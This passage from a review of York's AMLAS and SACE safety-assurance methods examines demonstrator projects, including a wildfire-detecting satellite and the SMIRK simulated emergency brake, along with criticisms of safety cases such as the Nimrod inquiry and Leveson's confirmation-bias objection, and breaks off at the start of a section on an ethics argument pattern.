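The argument pattern still has a weakness because it lets a team support a requirement with evidence at the requirement's own level, an argument about the level below, or both. A team could therefore complete the pattern for the whole robot using only tests of its parts. This would go against the safety process that SACE assumes, which includes verification at every level. For the blind corner, a reviewer should expect tests with the complete robot.

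McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that York's methods are imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs. They also said in 2024 that people had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE.

### Can anyone describe an open environment completely?

Everything after stage 1 depends on the description of the operating context. If a scenario is missing, nobody analyses it or writes a requirement for it, and the tests may never include it. The argument pattern includes the claim that the relevant operating scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". Yet Hawkins and colleagues say in the same guidance that an open environment such as an urban street is impossible to describe exhaustively, because there are too many scenarios. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about all scenario-based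 methods. A team that used the pattern's wording for a city car would be making a claim that York considers unachievable.

York replies that engineers can make the unknown part smaller and design the system to cope with what remains. The first step is to limit the domain, which can work well in an office or a warehouse, where the operator controls who and what comes in. It works less well on a public street, because limiting a car to certain roads or to good weather doesn't limit what pedestrians do. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which presents a rail method influenced by SACE, describes SACE as intended for domains that are "complex but known", and these are where the method is strongest.

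The second step is to check the scenarios against experience. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using data from systems in operation, but they don't say how to judge what is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate is a standard statistical method for this. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If a robot has had 10,000 encounters and 40 kinds occurred only once, about one encounter in 250 will be of a new kind, or one every two or three days at 100 encounters a day. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides encounters into kinds, and it applies only to places like those in the data. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new encounters would be, but a reviewer would learn more from it than from a statement that experts found the list sufficient.

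The third part of the reply is resilience, the ability to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. Engineers don't need to list every object that might appear in a corridor if the robot stops for anything solid, because they can predict the type of failure, a collision with something undetected, without predicting the object. This seems to me the best part of York's answer, although it requires engineers to know how the harm would come about and sensors that respond to the unexpected object. A robot with only lidar might follow the rule and still hit a translucent wall.

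Stage 7 doesn't solve this problem, because its measures for leaving the operating context take effect when the system detects that it has crossed a boundary. An unforeseen event can happen well inside the boundary, in good weather and on a permitted road, without triggering them. The system's ordinary behaviour then has to be safe enough.

SACE covers only the work before deployment, but much of the best evidence about missing scenarios comes from using the system after it is deployed. A company can gather some of this evidence earlier by sending people to drive the same routes or, as AMLAS suggests, by running the software in the background.

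## Demonstrator projects in healthcare, driving, shipping and space, 2018 to 2026

York's programme funded 26 demonstrator projects, in which universities, companies and public bodies tried out safety assurance on particular machines. Many produced methods, requirements or advice. The fullest safety case from the projects is for a satellite system that detects wildfires.

### How York chose and funded the projects

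The first call, in July 2018, offered between £100,000 and £500,000 each to up to ten projects. According to the University of York's *AAIP press release*, the projects had to be "real-world" demonstrators that dealt directly with the safety of robots and autonomous systems. Applicants had about two months to apply. After another round of awards in 2019, the university put the programme's investment at almost £3 million.

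The University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* lists 11 projects in health and social care, four in driving, three in shipping, two each in manufacturing and aviation, and one each in mining, space, farming and quarrying. None is in the nuclear industry, although nuclear operators have used safety cases the longest. The projects ranged from a small feasibility study of how people perceive care robots to tests of inspection drones, first in a laboratory and then in Boulby Mine.

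The Centre for Assuring Autonomy later published a review of all 26 projects, which the University of York's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* calls a "compilation". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* values the projects at over £5.5 million, an average of about £210,000 each. It credits them with influencing safety assurance thinking worldwide and helping organisations make evidence-based decisions. These are the funder's claims about the projects' influence, and they do not include a reduction in accidents.

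Three York researchers, including the Centre's research director, wrote a more critical review. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) examined 22 of the projects, leaving out four in healthcare, to see whether each had considered the people, equipment and organisation around the new technology. Many had consulted users or other interested parties, but only one, ASSIST, had used a method for studying the whole working environment.

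ASSIST adapted an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The platform's makers had previously piloted it in Copenhagen. Researchers observed and interviewed staff, and sorted their findings under six headings: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment. They used the findings to recommend how the service should use the AI.

### Sepsis treatment and intravenous infusion

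The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned by reinforcement learning, and the project team applied AMLAS to it before York had written a version of the method for that kind of learning.

Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages, scoping and requirements, were a significant challenge because the illness and the hospital setting are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatment scenarios, then worked out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. They used this analysis to derive safety requirements and constraints, including some on how the model learned.

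A standard way to constrain reinforcement learning is to change the reward. If r is the original reward for a dose, the developers can train the model on

r′ = r − λu

where u is 1 if the dose falls within an unsafe scenario and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a large dose of fluid has an expected reward of 5, the next best choice has a reward of 1, and the patient already has too much fluid. With a penalty of 3, the model would still recommend the large dose. With a penalty of 10 it would not, but so large a penalty might also stop it from recommending an unusual dose that a particular patient needs. Clinicians would have to justify the choice of λ as well as the list of unsafe scenarios.

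Paterson and colleagues present the outcome as a set of requirements and constraints. They do not describe any effect on patients or say that the AI Clinician is in clinical use. An effect on patients is difficult to establish from old hospital records, because these show what happened after the doses doctors gave, not after the doses the model would have recommended.

Preston and colleagues think the sepsis team should have considered the wider work of the hospital at several stages of AMLAS. For example, a correct recommendation may come too late if the nurse who has to act on it is busy with another patient.

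The SAM project, on intravenous infusion in intensive care, started from the clinical system rather than the technology. Preston and colleagues describe it as combining engineering with human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. They warn that automation in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside. A nurse who adjusts an infusion pump can also notice that the patient's breathing has changed. If the pump adjusts itself, dosing may become more accurate but some of these informal checks may be lost, and testing the pump's software would not reveal the loss.

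SAM therefore contributed an analysis of safety problems. Preston and colleagues mention no measured change in medication errors. They also found that only ASSIST used a method for studying the wider system, which is hard to reconcile with their description of SAM unless SAM examined the clinical system without a formal method.

### Driving

The TIGARS project looked for gaps in the assurance of the first self-driving road vehicles. According to Adelard's *TIGARS*, Adelard, a British safety consultancy, led the project, and the York programme funded it jointly with the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. After a workshop with Japanese partners, the team identified gaps in the assurance of an experimental vehicle and experimented on a "donkey car", a small self-driving model car.

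Preston and colleagues report that the TIGARS team used two methods to develop requirements for resilience. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis looks for control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, such as braking too late or for too long. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ordinary variations in several tasks that could combine to cause trouble.

The TIGARS team also set out what the argument for a vehicle must cover at a minimum:

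- what the system is
- the environment in which it will work
- how much trust that environment demands
- whether the system is trustworthy enough to deploy
- whether it will remain so when the environment changes

The last item extends past deployment, where SACE stops. The list covers what to argue, but a team still has to supply the evidence. Experiments with a model car can help develop assurance methods, but they reveal little about the risks of a vehicle that weighs over a tonne and shares a road with pedestrians.

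A second driving project, SafeSCAD, trained a neural network to predict how a driver would respond when the car handed back control. The team also measured aleatory uncertainty, which is variation that would remain however much data they collected. This variation matters because a handover timed for the average driver would be unsafe for slower ones. If drivers took five seconds on average but one in 20 took 12, a car at 70 mph would travel about 220 metres further before the slow driver took over. SafeSCAD's final report called its framework "human-centred". Preston and colleagues disagree because the project concentrated on the driver and the network rather than starting from the wider system around them.

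### Shipping and air traffic control

ALADDIN developed ways to detect unusual behaviour and diagnose faults in marine autonomous systems. The team also assembled a panel to discuss how people and AI would work together at sea, how transparent the technology should be and what data it would need. Preston and colleagues describe the aims and the panel but give no error rates for the detector.

A safety argument for such a detector would depend heavily on its error rates. Suppose a vessel develops a fault in one of every 1,000 hours, and the detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. In 100,000 hours it would catch 99 faults and give 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. Preston and colleagues point out that people who supervise several ships remotely already risk mental overload, which this many false alarms would worsen.

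One of the other two shipping projects, BOAUT, studied the limits within which an autonomous ship stays safe when it leaves its planned path. The other, at Swansea University, examined the legal position of seafarers on autonomous ships and of staff in remote control centres.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy asked the audience at its maritime launch event what was holding back autonomous shipping. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* reports three main answers: safety assurance, the business case and regulation. The audience was perhaps more likely than most to name safety assurance, since the centre works on it.

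In 2025 the Centre followed with "A Star to Steer By", a four-year, £750,000 partnership with DNV on AI-based navigation. DNV is a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks that ships comply. The partners plan to identify basic safety requirements for autonomous navigation, turn them into argument patterns, test the patterns on example systems and write guidance for the industry. They intend to cover both the AI models and the wider maritime environment they work in.

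York will lead on the patterns, and DNV will check that the requirements are practical for operators and regulators. This could be a harder test than many earlier demonstrators faced, because DNV's business includes judging whether evidence about a ship is good enough. But DNV would benefit commercially from an accepted method, so its approval would not be entirely disinterested.

The partnership has no published results yet. DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits* describes only "initial lines of enquiry" in early 2026, when the two doctoral researchers DNV funds had not started their projects. One will study argument patterns, and the other will study AI that uses world models, which predict how its surroundings will change.

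In aviation, the WIZARD project tried "Wizard of Oz" prototyping as a low-cost way to design decision-making tools for air traffic control. A person plays the part of a tool that has not been built yet, so designers can observe how controllers would work with it. This could reveal hazards early, but it provides no evidence about the errors that the finished software would make.

### The wildfire detector: from two hazards to four requirements

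The ACTIONS project designed a system of eight small satellites that look for wildfires. The company Craft Prospect led the project, with York and Global Surface Intelligence as partners, according to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*. A neural network on each satellite marks the pixels that show fire in an image, and the satellite sends the fire's location to the ground as a short text message.

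Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, explain that running the network on the satellite saves transmission time, because the satellite can send alerts instead of images. An image takes up 20.4 megabytes and an alert 5 kilobytes. At 10 megabits a second, sending 30 images takes about eight minutes, which is as long as a satellite stays in contact with the ground station, while sending 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds.

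The team considered using the system over the US state of Oregon. Its safety assessment identified two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire or go to one that did not exist. The team derived four requirements for the whole service from these hazards, then restated three of them for the detector.

| Hazard | Requirement for the service | Requirement for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
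| Missed fire | Locate a fire within 200 metres of its true position | Mark no point 6 or more pixels outside the real fire |
| Missed fire | Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites photograph | Identify 95% of fires above a standard threshold of intensity |
| False alert | Give no more false alerts than the existing service, 52 a month | Report no more than 52 non-existent fires a month |

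The detector also had to meet its requirements across different land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons. The figures of 95% and 52 come from FIRMS, a NASA fire-alert service that the team treated as the current standard.

Each translation has a weakness that is fairly easy to find from the argument. An error of six pixels is 180 metres, which leaves only 20 metres for all other sources of error, including the satellite's position and aim. The satellites pass over the ground at 7.14 kilometres a second, so a timing error of three milliseconds would use up the 20 metres.

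The team did not assign the detector any of the three-hour requirement because the time depends mainly on how often satellites pass over and how fast they communicate. But the detector is not meant to work at night, so a fire that starts at 8 p.m. could go undetected until morning. Daytime coverage also looks limited. By a rough calculation, eight satellites taking images 32.5 kilometres wide would photograph a given place in Oregon in daylight about once a week if their cameras point straight down. They could photograph chosen places more often by aiming their cameras, but not the whole state.

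The 95% requirement became weaker when the team translated it from the service to the detector. The service requirement covers all active fires in the images, but the detector requirement excludes low-intensity fires and those smaller than 30 by 30 metres. The system is meant to give early warning, and many dangerous fires start small or at low intensity.

The limit on false alerts is also generous. FIRMS produces about 52 false alerts a month for the whole United States, among some 5,000 detections. The team used the same number as the limit for Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. Scaled by area, the limit would be one or two a month.

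### Data and internal tests

The team trained the detector on satellite images of South America taken in 2018. A set of rules had labelled the fires automatically, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues knew that the rules could mistake intense heat in cities for fire. They checked a selection of the labels against the images and accepted a small level of error as normal for a large data set.

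They also required data for combinations of all the conditions in which the detector had to work. There are 5 kinds of land, 3 sizes of fire, 2 intensities, 5 levels of cloud, 3 times of day and 4 seasons, which makes 1,800 combinations. As evidence, they give a review of each condition and a statement that the balance was good. Hawkins (2023), in *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management*, names the requirements and the sufficiency of the data as the most challenging parts of assuring machine learning.

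Early versions of the network missed significant areas of fire. The developers cut their images into smaller tiles, 48 pixels square, partly to include more fires cut off by the edge of an image. They then tested the detector on 1,000 tiles, and it missed a fire in eight of them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it identified 99.2% of fires, and they report no false detections.

The first figure is probably good enough, even though it is a share of all the tiles rather than of the fires. The detector would meet the 95% requirement if at least 160 of the tiles contained a fire.

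The claim of no false detections is much weaker, because it depends on a threshold that the team chose after analysing the scores. The team counted a false detection only if the intersection over union (IoU) for the area without fire fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the detector could mark 23 of them as burning in a tile with no fire and still score above 0.99. At 30 metres to a pixel, those 23 pixels cover about two hectares.

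### Independent tests and simulation

People from another organisation collected the verification images, as AMLAS recommends. They chose one region for each kind of land: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Tokyo for urban land, southern New England for industrial land and the Canadian prairie for grassland. The developers did not know which images contained fires.

The detector failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. On one of the other images, it failed because it put the fire in the wrong place, and the team could not explain why. The urban failures are consistent with the known weakness in the training labels, from which the network may have learned to treat hot city surfaces as fires. Hawkins and colleagues do not test this explanation.

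They conclude that the detector is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should document this limitation. This is a proper use of a safety case, but the satellites would still photograph Oregon's cities. The system would need a reliable way to discard urban alerts, and somebody would have to decide where a city ends, which matters because fires at the edges of towns threaten many people.

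The verification images also included no fires between 30 and 100 metres long, although these were within the detector's scope. The testers chose only fires longer than 100 metres or shorter than 30 metres, and the shorter ones were outside the scope.

Finally, the team ran the detector on realistic hardware in a simulated mission, using real images of Oregon. It had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times of day, so people inspected the images by eye instead. They counted errors in three ways, depending on how they treated doubtful pixels.

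| Treatment of doubtful cases | Missed fires | False detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Missed fires were below 1% on every count, well within the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues say that the detector met the limit of 52 false detections a month on the first two counts and "marginally missed" it on the third, although the third count, 96, is 85% above the limit. They also describe the results as coming from a single "pass" of a satellite, in which the detector reported 921 fires. If so, even the moderate count of 27 would reach more than half the monthly limit in one pass.

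Comparing proportions avoids this problem. About 1% of the fires that FIRMS reports in the United States are false. For the detector, the share was about 3% on the moderate count and 10% on the critical count. On this evidence, the detector is good at finding fires but may well give more false alerts than the service it is supposed to match.

The team had not installed the detector on a satellite when it published the safety case, so it carried out the last stage of AMLAS only in simulation. Hawkins and colleagues believe theirs is the first fully developed safety case for an ML component. But *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent application of AMLAS to emergency braking, appeared five months before they submitted their paper.

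### Did any of the systems become safer?

The wildfire project shows that a team can complete most of an AMLAS safety case for a realistic component, and that outsiders can then find faults in it. The ACTIONS team also found the documents useful for building trust with customers and partners. However, a customer who read that the detector made no false detections in internal tests might trust it more than it deserves.

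The best evidence of a safety benefit is that the team discovered before launch that the detector fails in cities. Limiting its urban use could prevent false alerts. AMLAS deserves some credit because it requires independent tests across the operating context. However, a careful team might have run the same tests without AMLAS, and the project had no second team for comparison.

Paterson and colleagues claim only that the published studies show "some evidence of applicability". York is evaluating AMLAS further through case studies. These will provide qualitative findings on whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case, but will not measure harm.

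The prostate cancer system is in clinical use and also undergoing trials, so there is evidence from real use. Engineers reconsidered its hazard analysis after problems emerged during deployment. This probably made the system safer, but Paterson and colleagues give no figures for patients before and after the change.

To test AMLAS directly, researchers would give the same task to teams that used the method and teams that did not, then compare their models on data the teams had not seen. They would need about 2,300 independent test cases for each model to reliably detect a fall in dangerous errors from 2% to 1%. They would also need many teams, because with only two, any difference might come from one team having better engineers.

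## What outside users and critics of safety cases found, 2009 to 2026

AMLAS and SACE both produce safety cases, so doubts about whether safety cases improve safety apply to them too. The most influential doubts came from an inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006. Later critics questioned the evidence for safety cases in general. A Swedish team also applied AMLAS independently of York.

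### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in the air. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. His report, the Nimrod Review, went before Parliament in October 2009, and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its summary. BAE Systems produced the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and a Ministry of Defence team produced the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. They missed serious fire risks from a hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling modification. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the loss.

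The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assume this have little reason to look hard for new hazards.

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for the large amount of paper that described the aircraft as safe when it was not. In a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he listed the faults of such safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. A team using AMLAS could make all these mistakes, since a reviewer can easily check that every document exists without checking whether any of them is right.

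Readers disagree about how far the review condemns safety cases themselves. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The summary better supports a narrower reading, that this safety case was a missed opportunity to prevent it. But Haddon-Cave also said that the whole military safety case regime had lost its way, so he didn't regard the Nimrod safety case as an isolated failure.

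He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator the government set up in 2010 after the review. British regulators have kept safety cases and now teach people about the Nimrod safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a list of "shortcomings and traps" from the review.

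### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

The best-known general objection comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016; York researchers date it to 2011) discusses how regulators decide whether a system is safe enough. Her main concern is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to ignore the rest. A team that has to argue that a warehouse cart is safe will tend to look for tests that the cart passes, and would probably choose different tests if it had to find out how the cart could kill someone.

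The bias may also affect regulators. On an email list for safety engineers in 2014, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in his reply, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seem to approach both the same way.

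These replies are professional impressions, and at most they suggest that safety cases are no worse than civil aircraft certification. Both could suffer from confirmation bias. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

York accepts part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a remedy in which engineers develop the argument one level at a time. After each level, they look for reasons why it might be wrong and address them before going on to the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the team updates it when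 the system or its use changes.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to a claim. A rebuttal is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt the link between the claim and its support. His example is an insulin pump. If the team claims that the pump never delivers a double dose and supports this with laboratory tests, a hospital's record of a double dose would rebut the claim. Learning that the laboratory tested an older version of the pump would undercut it, because the claim might still be true but the tests would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

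This is a sensible response to Leveson, but Hawkins illustrates the method without testing it. He and his co-authors had written in 2021 that an illustrative example has "explanatory value, but no external validity". The people looking for challenges to the argument may also have written it, so the method depends heavily on the independent review.

### How little evidence there is

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that safety cases work. A 2017 NASA report by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined what it would mean for them to do so. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list seven claims that it collected from supporters, including these:

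- Safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They make it clearer who is responsible for what.
- They offer a more efficient route to certification.

The evidence came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which people assessed their own practice. An engineer who spent a year on a safety case may believe it helped, but can't know what would have happened without it.

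In 2020 Mallory Graydon, a NASA researcher, turned these broad claims into narrower ones that researchers could test. Each states that a specific form of argument gives a specific person more of a specific benefit than an alternative would. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the narrower claims useful but incomplete, because they omit the type of system and the circumstances of its development. For example, a detailed argument may help with a new kind of autonomous aircraft but add nothing for a familiar braking system.

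The same problem affects attempts to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA study, found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The proposals usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past projects.

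*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists two further criticisms: that engineers have too little guidance on constructing an effective argument, and that safety cases depend on the culture of regulation around them. York's methods provide that guidance, but they can't ensure that a regulator has the time and expertise to challenge the resulting safety case.

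In 2021 the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and warned of a crisis of legitimacy. They also noted that very few people had reported reusing argument patterns, especially between organisations. AMLAS and SACE both depend on such patterns. In their 2025 paper on the BIG Argument, Habli and colleagues wrote that organisations adopt safety cases because of "face validity", meaning that they look as if they should work.

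Their defence is that almost every other safety activity has the same problem. Serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share data, so it is hard to show that any one activity prevented an accident. They add that a safety case always has some effect, if only because it takes money from other safety work. They therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed prescriptive standards. This is a fair way to frame the question, but a lack of evidence for other methods doesn't show that safety cases work.

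### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

The fullest independent test of AMLAS in this literature is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published in 2022 by Markus Borg and colleagues from Swedish research institutes and engineering companies. They built an emergency braking system called SMIRK and wrote a complete safety case for its learned component. They believed this was the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors, although York's researchers gave them a workshop. They published the software, the data and the safety case.

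SMIRK exists only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its operating context is deliberately easy:

- a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead
- a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed

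The system's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a small version of the YOLO detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, which the team calls a safety cage, then checks whether the image resembles the training data. It compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar. If the cage accepts the image, and simple rules find nothing physically implausible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, the car brakes as hard as it can.

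The safety cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that isn't a person. The team considered two hazards, ghost braking and failing to detect a pedestrian. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK fails to detect, but can do very little when the car brakes sharply for no reason.

The team produced all 34 artefacts that AMLAS calls for, including requirements, data sets, logs, test results and arguments. Borg and colleagues remark that even this minimal system needed a large safety case.

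### Did SMIRK meet its requirements?

The team created 4,928 scenes with pedestrians, using eight computer-generated figures. Three figures appeared in the development data and two in the internal tests. The verification data used the other three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests. The table gives some results for objects within 80 metres.

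| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections per 100 images | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Groups of five consecutive images in which it misses a pedestrian more than once | 1% as first written, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but this depends on which version of the second limit they use. Their specification requires success in 99% of groups, while their test report allows failure in 3% of them. Under the specification's wording, the detector fails the first requirement when it runs without the cage and the second when it runs with it.

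Within 80 metres, the cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but it increased the number of images in which the system missed a pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. That is still 2% of the images with a pedestrian, well within the separate limit on misses. About 92% of the extra misses were of the construction worker, whom the system now missed in 3.8% of images, compared with 0.1% for the woman. The three figures in the development data all wore ordinary clothes, so the cage may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

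Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, which makes a wrong rejection more serious. If the cage rejects a road worker in the first image, SMIRK won't use later, clearer images to correct the mistake, and the driver has to brake. The team chose this rule because only one object ever appears in a scene.

The 208,884 images in the verification data show only three people. The images are good evidence of how SMIRK responds to those three at many distances and angles, but very weak evidence of how it would respond to anyone else.

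### Braking tests

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple object, such as a cone or a cube. They repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for an object. Even if the 50 pedestrian tests were a random sample of encounters with pedestrians, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of such encounters.

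Braking did not stop the car from hitting the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK braked but barely reduced the speed. The car and the woman were approaching each other at 19 metres per second, which left about a second before impact. Hard braking should have slowed the car considerably in that time. A late radar warning could explain the result, but the tests would not have revealed one because they measured SMIRK's delay from when the radar gave its warning.

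This was also the only one of the 25 scenarios in which the pedestrian came straight towards the car. The team had reduced 2,430 possible combinations to 25, aiming to include every pair of conditions at least once. But six pedestrian figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, so 25 tests could not include them all. More tests of people approaching the car head-on would have shown whether the collision was unusual.

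None of these problems is hard to find in the published documents, which counts in favour of the safety case. The Nimrod safety case also contained errors, but outsiders could not download it. SMIRK also shows that a team can complete every AMLAS stage, with formal inspections and independent testers, and still overlook a mismatch between a requirement and its test.

### What the team found difficult

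Borg and colleagues found AMLAS workable and compatible with SOTIF, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. They used SOTIF to look at the whole system and AMLAS to list the evidence they needed for the machine-learned part. They had built prototypes before adopting either, and could still use what they had learned from that work.

Their hardest technical problem was finding examples of things that are not pedestrians. A real road has signs, animals and shadows that might fool a detector, but a simulated road contains only what somebody puts there. The team used five basic shapes, which are a poor substitute. They consider it an open question how to write data requirements for such examples. The simulated radar was also crude, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all the shapes. They accept that a better radar simulation might have changed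 the results.

The safety cage was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. It also failed to detect the basic shapes when it processed the whole image, because the background outweighed the small difference that an object made, so the team had to give it only the part of the image around the detected object.

Even the word "false" caused confusion. The test counted a detection as false if the detector found a person but drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one, although braking would have been the right response. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what its measurements meant, and recommends training for other projects.

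Companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Readers of a safety case would normally want that record to judge whether the people responsible were competent and independent. The team also struggled to find anyone willing to store 185 gigabytes of data after the project's funding ended.

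### After 2022

SMIRK is now four years old, and newer detectors may well perform better, but they wouldn't remove the conflicting limits, the narrow range of pedestrians or the gaps in the braking tests, because these come from how people specified and tested the system. Borg and colleagues suggested that others extend SMIRK to harder conditions, move it to other simulators and compare the results with tests on real vehicles.

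York has done much of the later development of AMLAS, including the 2025 version for reinforcement learning, so that work doesn't count as independent evaluation. The defence company Thales has carried out a naval evaluation. Neither SMIRK nor York's own demonstrators included a comparison of teams that used AMLAS with teams that did not.

### Studies that could settle the question

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study of aircraft software that would make such a comparison. Some projects would write a structured safety case in GSN. Others would keep a detailed log of hazards, or produce the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out whether engineers understood and controlled the hazards better, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

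They expect the answer to depend on how new the system is. A more rigorous argument might make little difference to the safety of a piloted airliner's wheel brakes, but reduce safety events in an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit the study would be expensive and that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice.

A rough calculation shows how large a study of accidents would have to be. Let a be the average number of accidents per product over five years without the method, and b the average with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many products in each group:

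n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If the method halved the accident rate from one per 20 products to one per 40, n would be about 940. Few industries make that many different autonomous systems, and copies of the same system would not count separately because they share a single safety case.

Testing whether the method helps people find faults would be much easier. Researchers could take a published project such as SMIRK, plant further errors in its documents, and give the same evidence to two groups of reviewers, with one group also receiving the AMLAS argument. If the argument raised the share of reviewers who found a given error from 40% to 60%, about 95 reviewers in each group would be enough to detect the improvement. The researchers should also count errors that the argument made reviewers less likely to notice, since Leveson's objection implies there would be some.

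## Ethics assurance arguments from York and the Alan Turing Institute, 2022 to 2026

Even a perfect safety case does not settle whether anyone should use the system. A driverless taxi service might injure nobody but still film everyone it passes and put taxi drivers out of work. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) proposed PRAISE, an argument pattern that covers such objections as well as safety. They draw it in GSN, the notation York also uses for AMLAS and SACE.

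### Why York put safety inside ethics

Porter and colleagues argue that avoiding harm is an ethical duty, so safety is already part of ethics. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm. PRAISE adds psychological harm, invasion of privacy, discrimination, lost jobs and environmental damage.

Habli and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that safety often involves trade-offs with fairness, privacy or people's control over their own lives. A bedroom camera may help a robot notice a fall, but the occupant loses privacy. If the safety case covers only physical harm, nobody has to justify that loss. Safety can also depend on the other values. For example, a human supervisor reduces risk only if free to overrule the machine. The BIG Argument therefore places PRAISE above the system's safety argument.

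### Four principles and one in support

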